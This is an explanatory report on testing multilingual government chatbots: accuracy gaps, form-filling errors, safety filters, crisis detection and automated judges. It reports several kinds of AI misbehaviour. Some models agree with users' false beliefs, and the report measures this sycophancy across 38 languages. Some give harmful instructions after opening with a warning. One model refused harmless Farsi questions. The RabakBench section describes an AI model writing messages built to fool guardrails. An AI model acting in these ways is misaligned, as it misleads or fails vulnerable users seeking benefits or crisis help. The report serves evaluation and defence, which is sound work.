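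Spanish messages also vary in wording and spelling. Many Spanish speakers in the United States say "aplicar para estampillas" for applying for food stamps, while a translated test would probably use "solicitar asistencia alimentaria". Someone who spells by ear may write "kiero aplikar". A chatbot could do well on the formal version and still fail to find the right page for the other two.

Other people will write in limited English, perhaps because they did not notice the language menu. The agency would probably count them as English users, though neither its English nor its Creole test covers messages like theirs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English (cited in Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*).

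An agency could collect real questions from its telephone staff and community organisations, remove personal details and keep the original spelling. To measure an accuracy gap between languages, it would also need equally informal English versions, because comparing informally typed Creole questions with polished English ones would not show whether the chatbot's errors came from the language or the typing.

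### Two tests built around public services

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used an AI model to write an English-language test of 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). AI-written questions tend to be stiff and full of keywords, so the researchers modelled theirs on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit. This should make the English more realistic, though people who post on Reddit may write differently from people who need help with a benefits letter.

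They tested 11 models by splitting each reply into separate claims and having a small AI model check them against the official answer. Let P be the share of the claims that the official answer supports. Let R be the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is

2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the official answer has 10 facts and the chatbot makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, then P is 0.75, R is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82. When used to assess benefits advice, this formula can miss important omissions. If the official answer has four facts, one of them the deadline, a reply that makes four supported claims about the form but omits the deadline gets a perfect score. The formula could therefore miss much of the problem in ISD's Spanish answers, where omissions were the main failure.

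The models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 when given no example answers, and none declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and a minority were very bad. Majithia and colleagues tested general models answering from memory, not GOV.UK Chat, so the scores are a baseline for what a model knows before it searches official pages. They plan to add other languages and point out that GOV.UK publishes in Welsh.

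The City of Amsterdam helped build a Dutch test based on what its staff wanted. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) asked an advisory board of nine city experts which values matter most when government uses a language model. The seven who replied rated inclusion highest, with factuality close behind, and rated knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data lowest. The board later agreed that it is acceptable for a model to fail to answer as long as it is honest about its limits, so the researchers added honesty as a separate measure. They also interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, who cared most about quality and factuality.

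The final test covers factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. The researchers consulted only people who worked with the city's systems and did not survey residents. A resident who reads little Dutch might have ranked these values differently, and might well have put knowledge of the city's own data near the top, since a chatbot with general knowledge is of limited use if it doesn't know local rules, such as those for parking.

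To test honesty, the researchers used 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or too little information. AI models generated the prompts from a set of examples, and people then checked, filtered and corrected them. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score of more than 30 models, 0.76, but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of these prompts, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning down as far as possible, which may have hurt GPT-5's results, but the gap is still a reason not to choose a model on factuality alone. They measured factuality with machine-translated general-knowledge tests because no suitable Dutch ones existed, and these tests do not cover Amsterdam's services.

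### Causes of the gap

A chatbot can be less accurate in another language because it has a weak command of that language, because its search favours English pages, or because no official page exists in it. The agency needs to know which cause applies, since a better model will not supply a missing page.

Errors caused by weak command of the language are clearest in tests without search. When an AI model graded answers to *HealMed*'s open-ended questions, 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms and 31% used the wrong language or switched between languages. Llama's poor results on Romanian claims in the fact-checking study show that supplying the right evidence does not always help.

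Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news that the BBC had published the same day in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from English sources that gave 10–12%. Across all six languages, more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none.

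The test questions differed between languages because each BBC service publishes its own stories. The Hindi service covered more local news, which the chatbots answered less accurately in every language. The researchers compared questions on the same topic and found that the mix of topics explained only part of the difference in accuracy. Three AI models sorted the errors into types, but all three agreed on only 55% of them, so the 70% figure is approximate.

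A government chatbot that searches only official pages can still use the wrong source, even though it won't cite Wikipedia. A Creole question about Florida's rules may match a federal page in Creole better than the state's page in English. The answer would then describe the general programme accurately but get Florida's rules wrong.

When an agency has never published a page in Creole, the chatbot has to choose its own word for each programme and form, and it may choose a different one next time. The user then cannot match the answer to the agency's letter. According to ISD, De la Fuente thinks a shortage of Spanish sources may help explain the gap on election questions. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the chatbots cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. The Spanish answers were also at least as long.

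An agency could separate the causes of a gap between languages by repeating the test with some of the chatbot's work already done. Suppose the chatbot scores 85% in English and 60% in Creole, a gap of 25 points. The testers then supply the correct English page with each question, and the scores rise to 92% and 82%, which cuts the gap to 10 points. Finally, they replace the English page with a professional Creole translation for the Creole questions, which raises the Creole score to 88% and cuts the gap to 4. Roughly 15 points of the original gap came from search, 6 from the lack of a Creole page and 4 from the chatbot's weaker Creole, so the agency should fix the search first.

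### From answering questions to filing forms

Government portals are starting to complete tasks, such as submitting a renewal, instead of only answering questions. To do this, a model uses a tool, meaning it sends a structured instruction to another program. An error at this step can put a wrong record on file, even if the conversation looked fine.

*Lost in Execution* tested tool use in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language, and found that many attempts failed even though the model had understood the request and chosen the right tool. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) explains that models often copy a value in the user's language into a field that expects English. For example, a woman might tell the chatbot in Creole that her husband moved out in "janvye", and the chatbot might enter that word where the form expects "January". The chatbot can try again if the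 form rejects the entry, but if the field accepts any text, a caseworker may receive a word they cannot read.

Tests with longer tasks reveal a wider range of problems. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) translated a set of tasks involving email, calendars and other apps into ten languages and tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 83% of tasks in English within three attempts and 74% on average in the other languages. The gap widened to 14 points on a single attempt, which may be all that someone filing a benefits form gets. Most of the extra failures in the other languages came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor final message, and hardly any came from mistakes with numbers. Taking the wrong number of actions could mean that a benefits form is sent twice or never sent.

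The researchers attributed 55% of this model's gap to the model itself, 35% to bad translations in the test and 10% to errors by the automatic grader. A vendor whose product does badly in a translated test therefore has good reason to ask who checked the translation.

Agencies also have to decide whether to translate the instructions that tell the model how each tool works. *J-tau* (2026) found that capable models talking to Japanese users did about as well when these instructions stayed in English. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 68% to 55% when different tools had instructions in different languages. These results favour keeping the internal instructions in English and translating only what the user sees. But Japanese has plenty of digital text, so an agency would need to check whether this holds for Creole.

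Voice services must also get names and identity checks right. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) tested voice assistants with simulated callers and found that performance in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi largely matched performance in English. The assistants did worse in Korean and Mandarin, partly because they failed to verify callers or misheard details such as names. Some of these failures may have come from the test itself, because the instructions for some simulated Korean and Mandarin callers were unclear about which name was the family name. Real callers will have the same difficulty if a form asks for a "last name" and their family name comes first.

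If these studies omit an agency's language, the agency could start with *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025), which has about 900 tool requests in each of 52 languages. A vendor with no test results in the agency's language has little basis for promising that its product can file forms in it.

### Using published scores

Samson and colleagues recommend using their scores to shortlist models, then testing those models on the actual task. Staff they interviewed, including technical staff, struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their own projects. Some said that, given raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the top-scoring model even if another was as good in practice and better in other respects.

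Published scores usually come from testing a model without the agency's pages, search software, instructions or filters, any of which can change the result. A model that scores 90% in Vietnamese may do much worse if the agency's search tool cannot match Vietnamese questions to English pages, and a weaker model may do well if the agency has good Vietnamese pages.

Scores also go out of date when rules change. In ISD's test, all six chatbots gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania's mail ballots in at least one language. Their answers did not reflect a 2025 court ruling that a missing or wrong date on the envelope is not enough to reject a ballot. When an agency changes a deadline, it needs to know by the next day whether its chatbot gives the new date in every language, and it can find out only by testing that chatbot itself.

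## Tests for harmful answers across languages

A chatbot can give correct information and still harm the person who asked for it. Suppose the woman in Florida asks in Creole for her renewal deadline, and adds that her baby has had a fever for three days and now won't wake up to feed. A reply with the right date would pass an accuracy test, but she needs to call an ambulance. A public-service assistant can do harm in several ways:

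- It misses an emergency, as in this example.
- It encourages self-harm, for instance by agreeing with a man who has lost his benefits that his family would be better off without him.
- It uses abusive or biased wording, such as treating a Somali speaker's question about child benefit as an attempt to cheat.
- It exposes someone's immigration status, perhaps by copying a remark about an expired visa into a record that other agencies can read.
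- It agrees with a false belief. Someone writes "I have until the 30th, right?" and it answers yes, although the deadline is the 15th.
- It refuses a legitimate question, such as whether a woman who has left a violent husband can claim on her own.

### Why English safety training may not carry over

After a language model's initial training, developers train it further on examples of good and bad behaviour so that it declines dangerous requests and responds carefully to people in distress. Most of these examples are in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that safe behaviour learned in well-represented languages often weakens in others. But some of it does transfer. The review describes one study that found a similar internal pattern behind refusals in several languages, and another in which training on a few well-chosen languages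 improved safety in many more.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined what happens inside models when they process harmful requests. Requests in low-resource languages, whether translated literally or rewritten for the local culture, were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use for harmful requests in English. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers. An agency usually cannot inspect a commercial model in this way, so it has to test the model's behavior.

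### Singapore's test of safety filters

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, helped build RabakBench, one of the most detailed tests of guardrails in local languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the test, which began in Singlish, an English-based creole with many words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language.

The researchers collected comments from local web forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. They also had one AI model write messages intended to fool five existing guardrails, while a second model suggested improvements. A human reviewer removed messages that made no sense or did not fit local usage, leaving 1,341.

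Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples for hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The researchers compared the labels from six AI models with these, chose the three models that matched best, and used their majority vote to label every message.

The paper's detailed results compare each AI labeller with the human consensus and report agreement of 0.68 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance. If two labellers agree 90% of the time and would agree 65% of the time by chance alone, kappa is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71. Researchers usually call this substantial agreement. The paper's summary gives a range of 0.70 to 0.80 and calls it "inter-annotator agreement", which could be mistaken for agreement between people. The detailed results are not evidence that Singlish speakers agree with each other about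 what is harmful.

Professionals chose or wrote the best translations of 20 messages into the other languages, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini then used these as examples to translate the full set, with instructions to keep the rudeness because many models soften offensive text. The finished test has 5,364 examples. When speakers rated a sample of 200 machine translations out of 5, Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, both close to the scores for the human-approved translations. Tamil averaged 2.49, against 3.30 for the approved ones.

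The poor Tamil translations matter because each one kept the label of its Singlish original. If a translation lost the threat in a message, a guardrail would be right to let it through, but the test would count that as a miss.

The researchers ran 13 guardrails on the test. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for eight of them. F1 combines the share of unsafe messages that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

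| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
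| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

The other five averaged between about 32 and 70. WildGuard did nearly as well as the best filters in Singlish but caught almost nothing in Tamil, so an agency that tested it only in a form of English would have badly overestimated its performance in Tamil. LlamaGuard 4's best language was Tamil, despite the poor translations. The ranking of languages therefore differs between filters.

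About 77% of the messages in RabakBench are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 score of about 87, which is higher than any guardrail's average. A high F1 score is thus weak evidence that a filter will let ordinary questions through. Four of the 13 guardrails were also among the five that the researchers had set out to fool, which probably lowered their scores. The two best performers had some help, since gpt-oss-safeguard received the test's own definitions of harm and Qwen3Guard got credit for messages it rated only "controversial".

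Chua and colleagues, who built the test, seem unsure how to classify one phrase. They say that Singaporeans commonly talk of jumping onto the metro track to express frustration, and they criticise guardrails for treating this as a serious sign of self-harm. But their instructions to the AI labellers list a very similar sentence, about failing exams, as an example of suicidal thoughts. Both readings are reasonable without more context. A benefits chatbot could ask whether the person is safe, which a filter that only blocks or passes messages cannot do.

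RabakBench has no category for privacy or false information, so a guardrail could get a perfect score on it and still let a chatbot reveal someone's immigration status.

### How false alarms and misses trade off

An agency has to decide how to weigh missed unsafe questions against wrongly flagged safe ones, and an F1 score doesn't show a guardrail's rate of either. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing guardrails in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Turkish and Canadian French. On the simplest questions, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 27% of the safe ones, while LlamaGuard 3 8B caught 34% and flagged 3%.

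Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are unsafe. At these rates, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch about 19 of the 20 but also block about 265 safe messages. LlamaGuard 3 would block only about 29 safe messages but miss 13 unsafe ones. The safe questions in BabelSafe are designed to resemble unsafe ones, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use. An agency can send flagged messages to a staff member instead of refusing them, but 265 extra conversations in Creole would overwhelm an office with one Creole speaker.

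A filter tuned on English can pass more harmful text and block more harmless text in another language. Many filters give each text a risk score and block it above a threshold. Suppose an agency tests its filter in English and sets the threshold at 0.5. A reply telling a desperate user that nobody would miss them scores 0.9, and a question about benefits after domestic violence scores 0.3, so the filter handles both correctly. In Creole, the same reply may score only 0.4 because the filter fails to detect its meaning, and the question may score 0.6 because the filter detects only the word "vyolans" (violence). The filter then passes the harmful reply and blocks the harmless question. No threshold corrects both errors, because any value low enough to block the reply also blocks the question, so the agency needs a filter that scores Creole more accurately.

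Guardrails can also be worse at judging a chatbot's answers than people's questions. In BabelSafe, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 44% of the unsafe answers, although the researchers had deliberately made these subtle.

The 13 settings in BabelSafe all use languages with plenty of digital text. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, found that guardrails scored highest in English and called those English results a "deceptive ceiling". *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a small filter on English and African-language examples, an approach that could help agencies with small budgets. The filter performed competitively with much larger ones, though it was still better in English.

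An agency can also give some filters its own rules. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, by the company Mozilla.ai, describes a test with 30 scenarios for asylum seekers and refugees, each in English and Farsi. One rule forbids the assistant from implying that all refugees share the same background, and another requires it to acknowledge that procedures vary by region. On its *Technical Content* page, Mozilla.ai reports that the guardrails scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies. Translating the rules therefore does not ensure that a filter applies them equally.

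### Emergencies that emerge during a conversation

People in danger may not say so in their first message, or may deny it. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots over whole conversations. One AI model plays the person seeking help, and another scores the transcript on 19 measures, including whether the chatbot recognises a crisis and offers suitable local help. The test exists in Mexican Spanish and US English, but the published results cover only Mexican Spanish, so they do not measure whether chatbots perform worse in one language than the other.

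In one scenario, a 35-year-old woman insists that she is fine, "solo un poco floja" (just a little tired). She then mentions that she has not eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled therapy because there is no point. A filter that reads each message separately could easily miss the danger. The scoring also includes indirect Spanish expressions of despair. It expects Mexican helplines instead of the American number, 988, which would be wrong for someone in Mexico even if the rest of the message were perfectly translated.

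EMPATH can test a finished product, including its instructions and filters, but Chacón Sartori has so far published results only for three general models without instructions or filters. Chacón Sartori also works for MindSurf, a company that developed an earlier test for emotional-support systems, but none of MindSurf's products was among the three models tested.

The models' average scores were close, at 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05 out of 10, but their scores on individual measures differed by up to six points. A stricter scoring method changed which model came first. Most worryingly, Claude Opus 4.7's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 across five runs of the same scenarios. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for recognising a crisis in its first test, but averaged 9.4 when the test was repeated.

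In another scenario, an older man mentions that his father beat him as a child, then changes the subject to paying for medicine. DeepSeek V4 Pro brought the abuse up again in three of ten runs. If a chatbot fails 30% of the time, a single test has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and five tests have a 17% chance of all missing it (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). An agency should repeat its crisis scenarios many times in each language and look at the worst results as well as the average.

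### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in 38 languages, using six freely downloadable models. For each opinion a user might express, they wrote one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated which reply the model was more likely to produce, averaging over the tokens (pieces of text) in each reply so that length would not decide the result. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the agreeing reply was more likely.

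| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as on harmless ones, such as entertainment. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training and vocabulary designed for some of those languages. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem in a language by working on it.

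Some of the increase may be due to poor comprehension instead of a stronger tendency to please the user, though the distinction matters little to the user. A model that understood neither reply would choose roughly at random and agree about half the time, close to several of the results in the last column. Random choice does not easily explain why several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, although differences in the wording of the two replies might.

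The study is only indirect evidence about government chatbots. Its models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and did not write their own replies, and the topics were opinions rather than deadlines. ISD's election test, which did use live answers from large chatbots, found them almost as good at rejecting false claims in Spanish as in English. An agency can test for this harm directly by asking each deadline question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong date that the user seems sure of. If the chatbot gives the 15th when asked neutrally but accepts the 30th when the user suggests it, the error comes from agreeing with the user rather than from missing information.

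A safety filter is unlikely to catch a wrong date, because developers design these filters mainly to detect content such as threats and hate, not false statements about benefits. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the filter ShieldGemma flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. LlamaGuard 3 did better.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of models by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The harm categories were privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Native speakers checked more than 6,000 newly translated prompts,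 and people graded the answers as acceptable or not.

The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but their scores are not labelled by name. One gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against deliberate misuse was the weakest category, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

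The graders' notes are at least as useful as the percentages. In several languages, models gave harmful instructions after beginning with a warning. In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi answer was not. When a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised reporting it and avoiding contact, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour. One model also often refused to answer harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi.

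A more basic failure with Cantonese prompts was answering in the wrong language. One model answered half of the prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. An English answer could be safe by the test's criteria but useless to someone who reads only Chinese.

These are early results from older models. The exercise dates from February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Most results come from a single run, and only one person graded the Farsi answers. The prompts were also in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from what people type in a chat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the network's later tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Those tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information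 in nine languages. Leaks are closer to the risk of a chatbot putting someone's immigration status in the wrong record.

### What a pass can establish

Passing a test shows that one version of a system handled a specific set of examples acceptably, as judged by a human or automated grader. This is useful for rejecting bad products and checking that an update has not made things worse. It is much weaker evidence that the system is safe for the public, partly because a chatbot can pass for the wrong reason.

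*AfriGuard* warns that garbled text in a low-resource language can look like a refusal, so a model may seem safer because it writes the language badly. The French graders in the joint exercise similarly found answers that counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. An agency can reduce this problem by mixing legitimate questions in with the harmful requests and requiring useful answers to them, so that a chatbot that writes nonsense in Creole would fail.

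As in the translation studies, a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. A chatbot that recognises all 20 emergencies in a written Creole test could still plausibly miss about one in seven overall. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an agency would need to test the chatbot on about 300 emergencies and find no misses. It should report emergency recall (the share of real emergencies that the chatbot recognises) separately from the overall safety score, as researchers did for a maternal health chatbot in India. In a combined score, hundreds of correctly blocked insults could hide several missed emergencies.

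## How far automated judges agree with native speakers

An automated judge is an AI model that grades another model's answers. It could grade thousands of Haitian Creole answers overnight for an agency that employs nobody who reads Creole. But if the judge is poor at Creole, its grades may be wrong, and the agency's staff could check neither the answers nor the grades.

### How a judge grades an answer

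A developer sets up a judge by writing instructions for a language model. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) explains that these instructions usually consist of a role for the model, a rubric (the criteria for each grade) and a format for the verdict. The developer then adds the question, the chatbot's answer and often a reference, meaning a correct answer or the official page. The judge returns a verdict, such as "correct" or a score from 1 to 5, sometimes with a one-sentence explanation.

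For the woman's question about renewing food assistance, the reference could be the same list of required facts a human grader would use, and the rubric could fail any answer that gets one of them wrong. If the chatbot tells her to send everything "apre 15" (after the 15th) instead of "anvan 15" (before the 15th), a judge that handles Creole poorly may still pass the answer because the number is right.

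A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, which helps an agency choose between products. But the better answer may still give the wrong date, so the agency also needs each answer graded on its own.

### Measuring agreement

To validate a judge, native speakers grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that the judge and the speaker grade alike. It can be very misleading when nearly all the answers are good, as in this invented example of 100 answers:

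| | Judge says good | Judge says bad |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker says good | 91 | 4 |
| Speaker says bad | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent, but the judge missed four of the five bad ones. Cohen's kappa, which the RabakBench researchers used, allows for agreement by chance. The speaker and the judge each call 95% of the answers good. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of them. Kappa is then

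(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that approved everything would do even better on percentage agreement, with 95%, but its kappa would be 0.

*JuICE* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell if individual sentences contained a cultural or linguistic error. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was still high because most of the sentences had no errors.

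Kappa also has problems with one-sided samples. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), two native speakers reviewed six Swahili test templates and made the same decision about all six, so kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. An agency should therefore ask for the full table of verdicts, and especially for the share of bad answers the judge caught.

Some studies report a correlation instead, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate perfectly with native speakers and still pass answers they would fail.

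### Health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam

One of the most detailed comparisons comes from India. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) report a test they ran between June and August 2025 with five civil-society groups working in health care, four of which already had their own chatbots.

The researchers interviewed each group about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. They drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care of older people, plus a catch-all. Fifteen native speakers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions on these topics. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was how to control diabetes without taking the tablets. One side effect of the method was that several people wrote about rat bites after seeing an example about snakebite.

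The groups also shaped the grading criteria, though they did not always agree. One accepted a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer if it sent the person to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The groups thought a chatbot should start by asking for missing details, but this test allowed only one reply per question. The researchers settled on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness as the criteria.

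Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Sarvam-M answered every question. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, graded the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and recorded a voice note explaining each grade. They also compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, acting as automated judges, did the same grading.

The automated judges gave nearly everything close to top marks. The native speakers gave lower scores, and the spread of their scores relative to the average was about four times as large (0.27 against 0.07). They penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language that the judges tended to overlook.

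Each judge's scores correlated with the native speakers' at only about 0.13, while the two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. Sarvam-M's helpfulness scores had no statistically significant relationship with the human ones. This is probably partly because a judge that gives almost every answer the same score leaves little variation to correlate.

In the paired comparisons, people and automated judges all ranked Llama last. But people ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. An agency could have used GPT-4o to eliminate the weakest product, but not to choose the best.

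The human graders may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed with the automated judges. The graders were not doctors, and they found accuracy hard to assess even though they were asked only for their general impression. They also had no reference answers, because the researchers thought most of the questions had no single correct answer. A benefits office is in a better position because it can usually write down the correct deadline.

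### Agreement by language since 2024

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in 90,000 human and 30,000 automated evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. People and the automated judge agreed fairly well when comparing two answers, but less well when scoring one answer at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia.

Fu and Liu gave five judges the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task. A good judge would approve all of them. Consistency between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders. It was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved it.

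That average probably makes the judges look worse than they were. GPT-3.5 correctly approved 98% of the answers in a reading test, yet its kappa was 0.14, for the same reason as in the invented example above. But Llama 3.3 rejected nearly half of the correct translations. The study contained no wrong answers, so it cannot show how often a judge passes one, which is the error that should worry an agency most.

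The safety institutes' joint exercise included bad answers. Vij and colleagues report that the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. Japanese has far more digital text than Telugu, so the amount of text does not fully explain where judges fail. The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to test its DNA. The judge approved the reply because it was factual and cautious, but the human grader thought it helped the user go ahead.

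Automated judges did worse at assessing an AI agent's actions. In the network's later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human graders could see the judges' verdicts while grading, so independent graders might have disagreed more.

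Several studies from 2026 are more encouraging, mainly for narrow decisions or languages with plenty of text. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an automated judge and a native speaker chose between pairs of answers, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) had a judge sort errors into types, and people confirmed 104 of 117 labels across seven languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Kyrgyz. But they saw the judge's label before deciding, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, judges and people agreed more than 85% of the time in most languages on whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, but they agreed less often in Igbo.

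Automated judges do worse when they have to assess the language itself. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation between their ratings was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for language correctness, which was not statistically significant. The judges ranked GPT-2 above a much newer Russian model on language correctness, while native speakers did the opposite. For *ADAGE* (2026), three judges all failed to return a usable verdict on 7.7% of the Amharic items.

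Newer judges therefore seem good enough for simple decisions in major languages, but there is no clear sign that they match native speakers elsewhere. *JuICE* tested some of the most recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on long answers in English, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. No model found more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had found. Even this test may have been generous to some judges, because the researchers removed grammatical mistakes from the answers beforehand and kept only errors that every native speaker who checked them accepted.

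Many languages have no evidence on how well automated judges agree with native speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Only 23 checked the judge against people or known correct answers in at least one language, and some of those did so only in English. None of the 33 covered an indigenous language of the Americas, so this research gives an agency no basis for trusting a judge in Mixteco.

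### Leniency

A lenient judge is most harmful when an agency uses one pass mark for every language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges score professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest.

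The usual check on a judge is whether it prefers a good answer to a bad one. A judge can pass this check in every language and still score both answers too high in Hindi. When the researchers set a single pass mark for answers to safety questions, GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate differed by up to 20 percentage points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 33. The gap reached 43 points for reward models, which are judges that developers use to train other models.

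A separate pass mark for each language would help, but only if the software identifies the language correctly. In one test, a language detector labelled 44% of mixed English-Hindi messages as English. It applied the lower English pass mark to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. Creole messages that use English programme names could cause the same problem.

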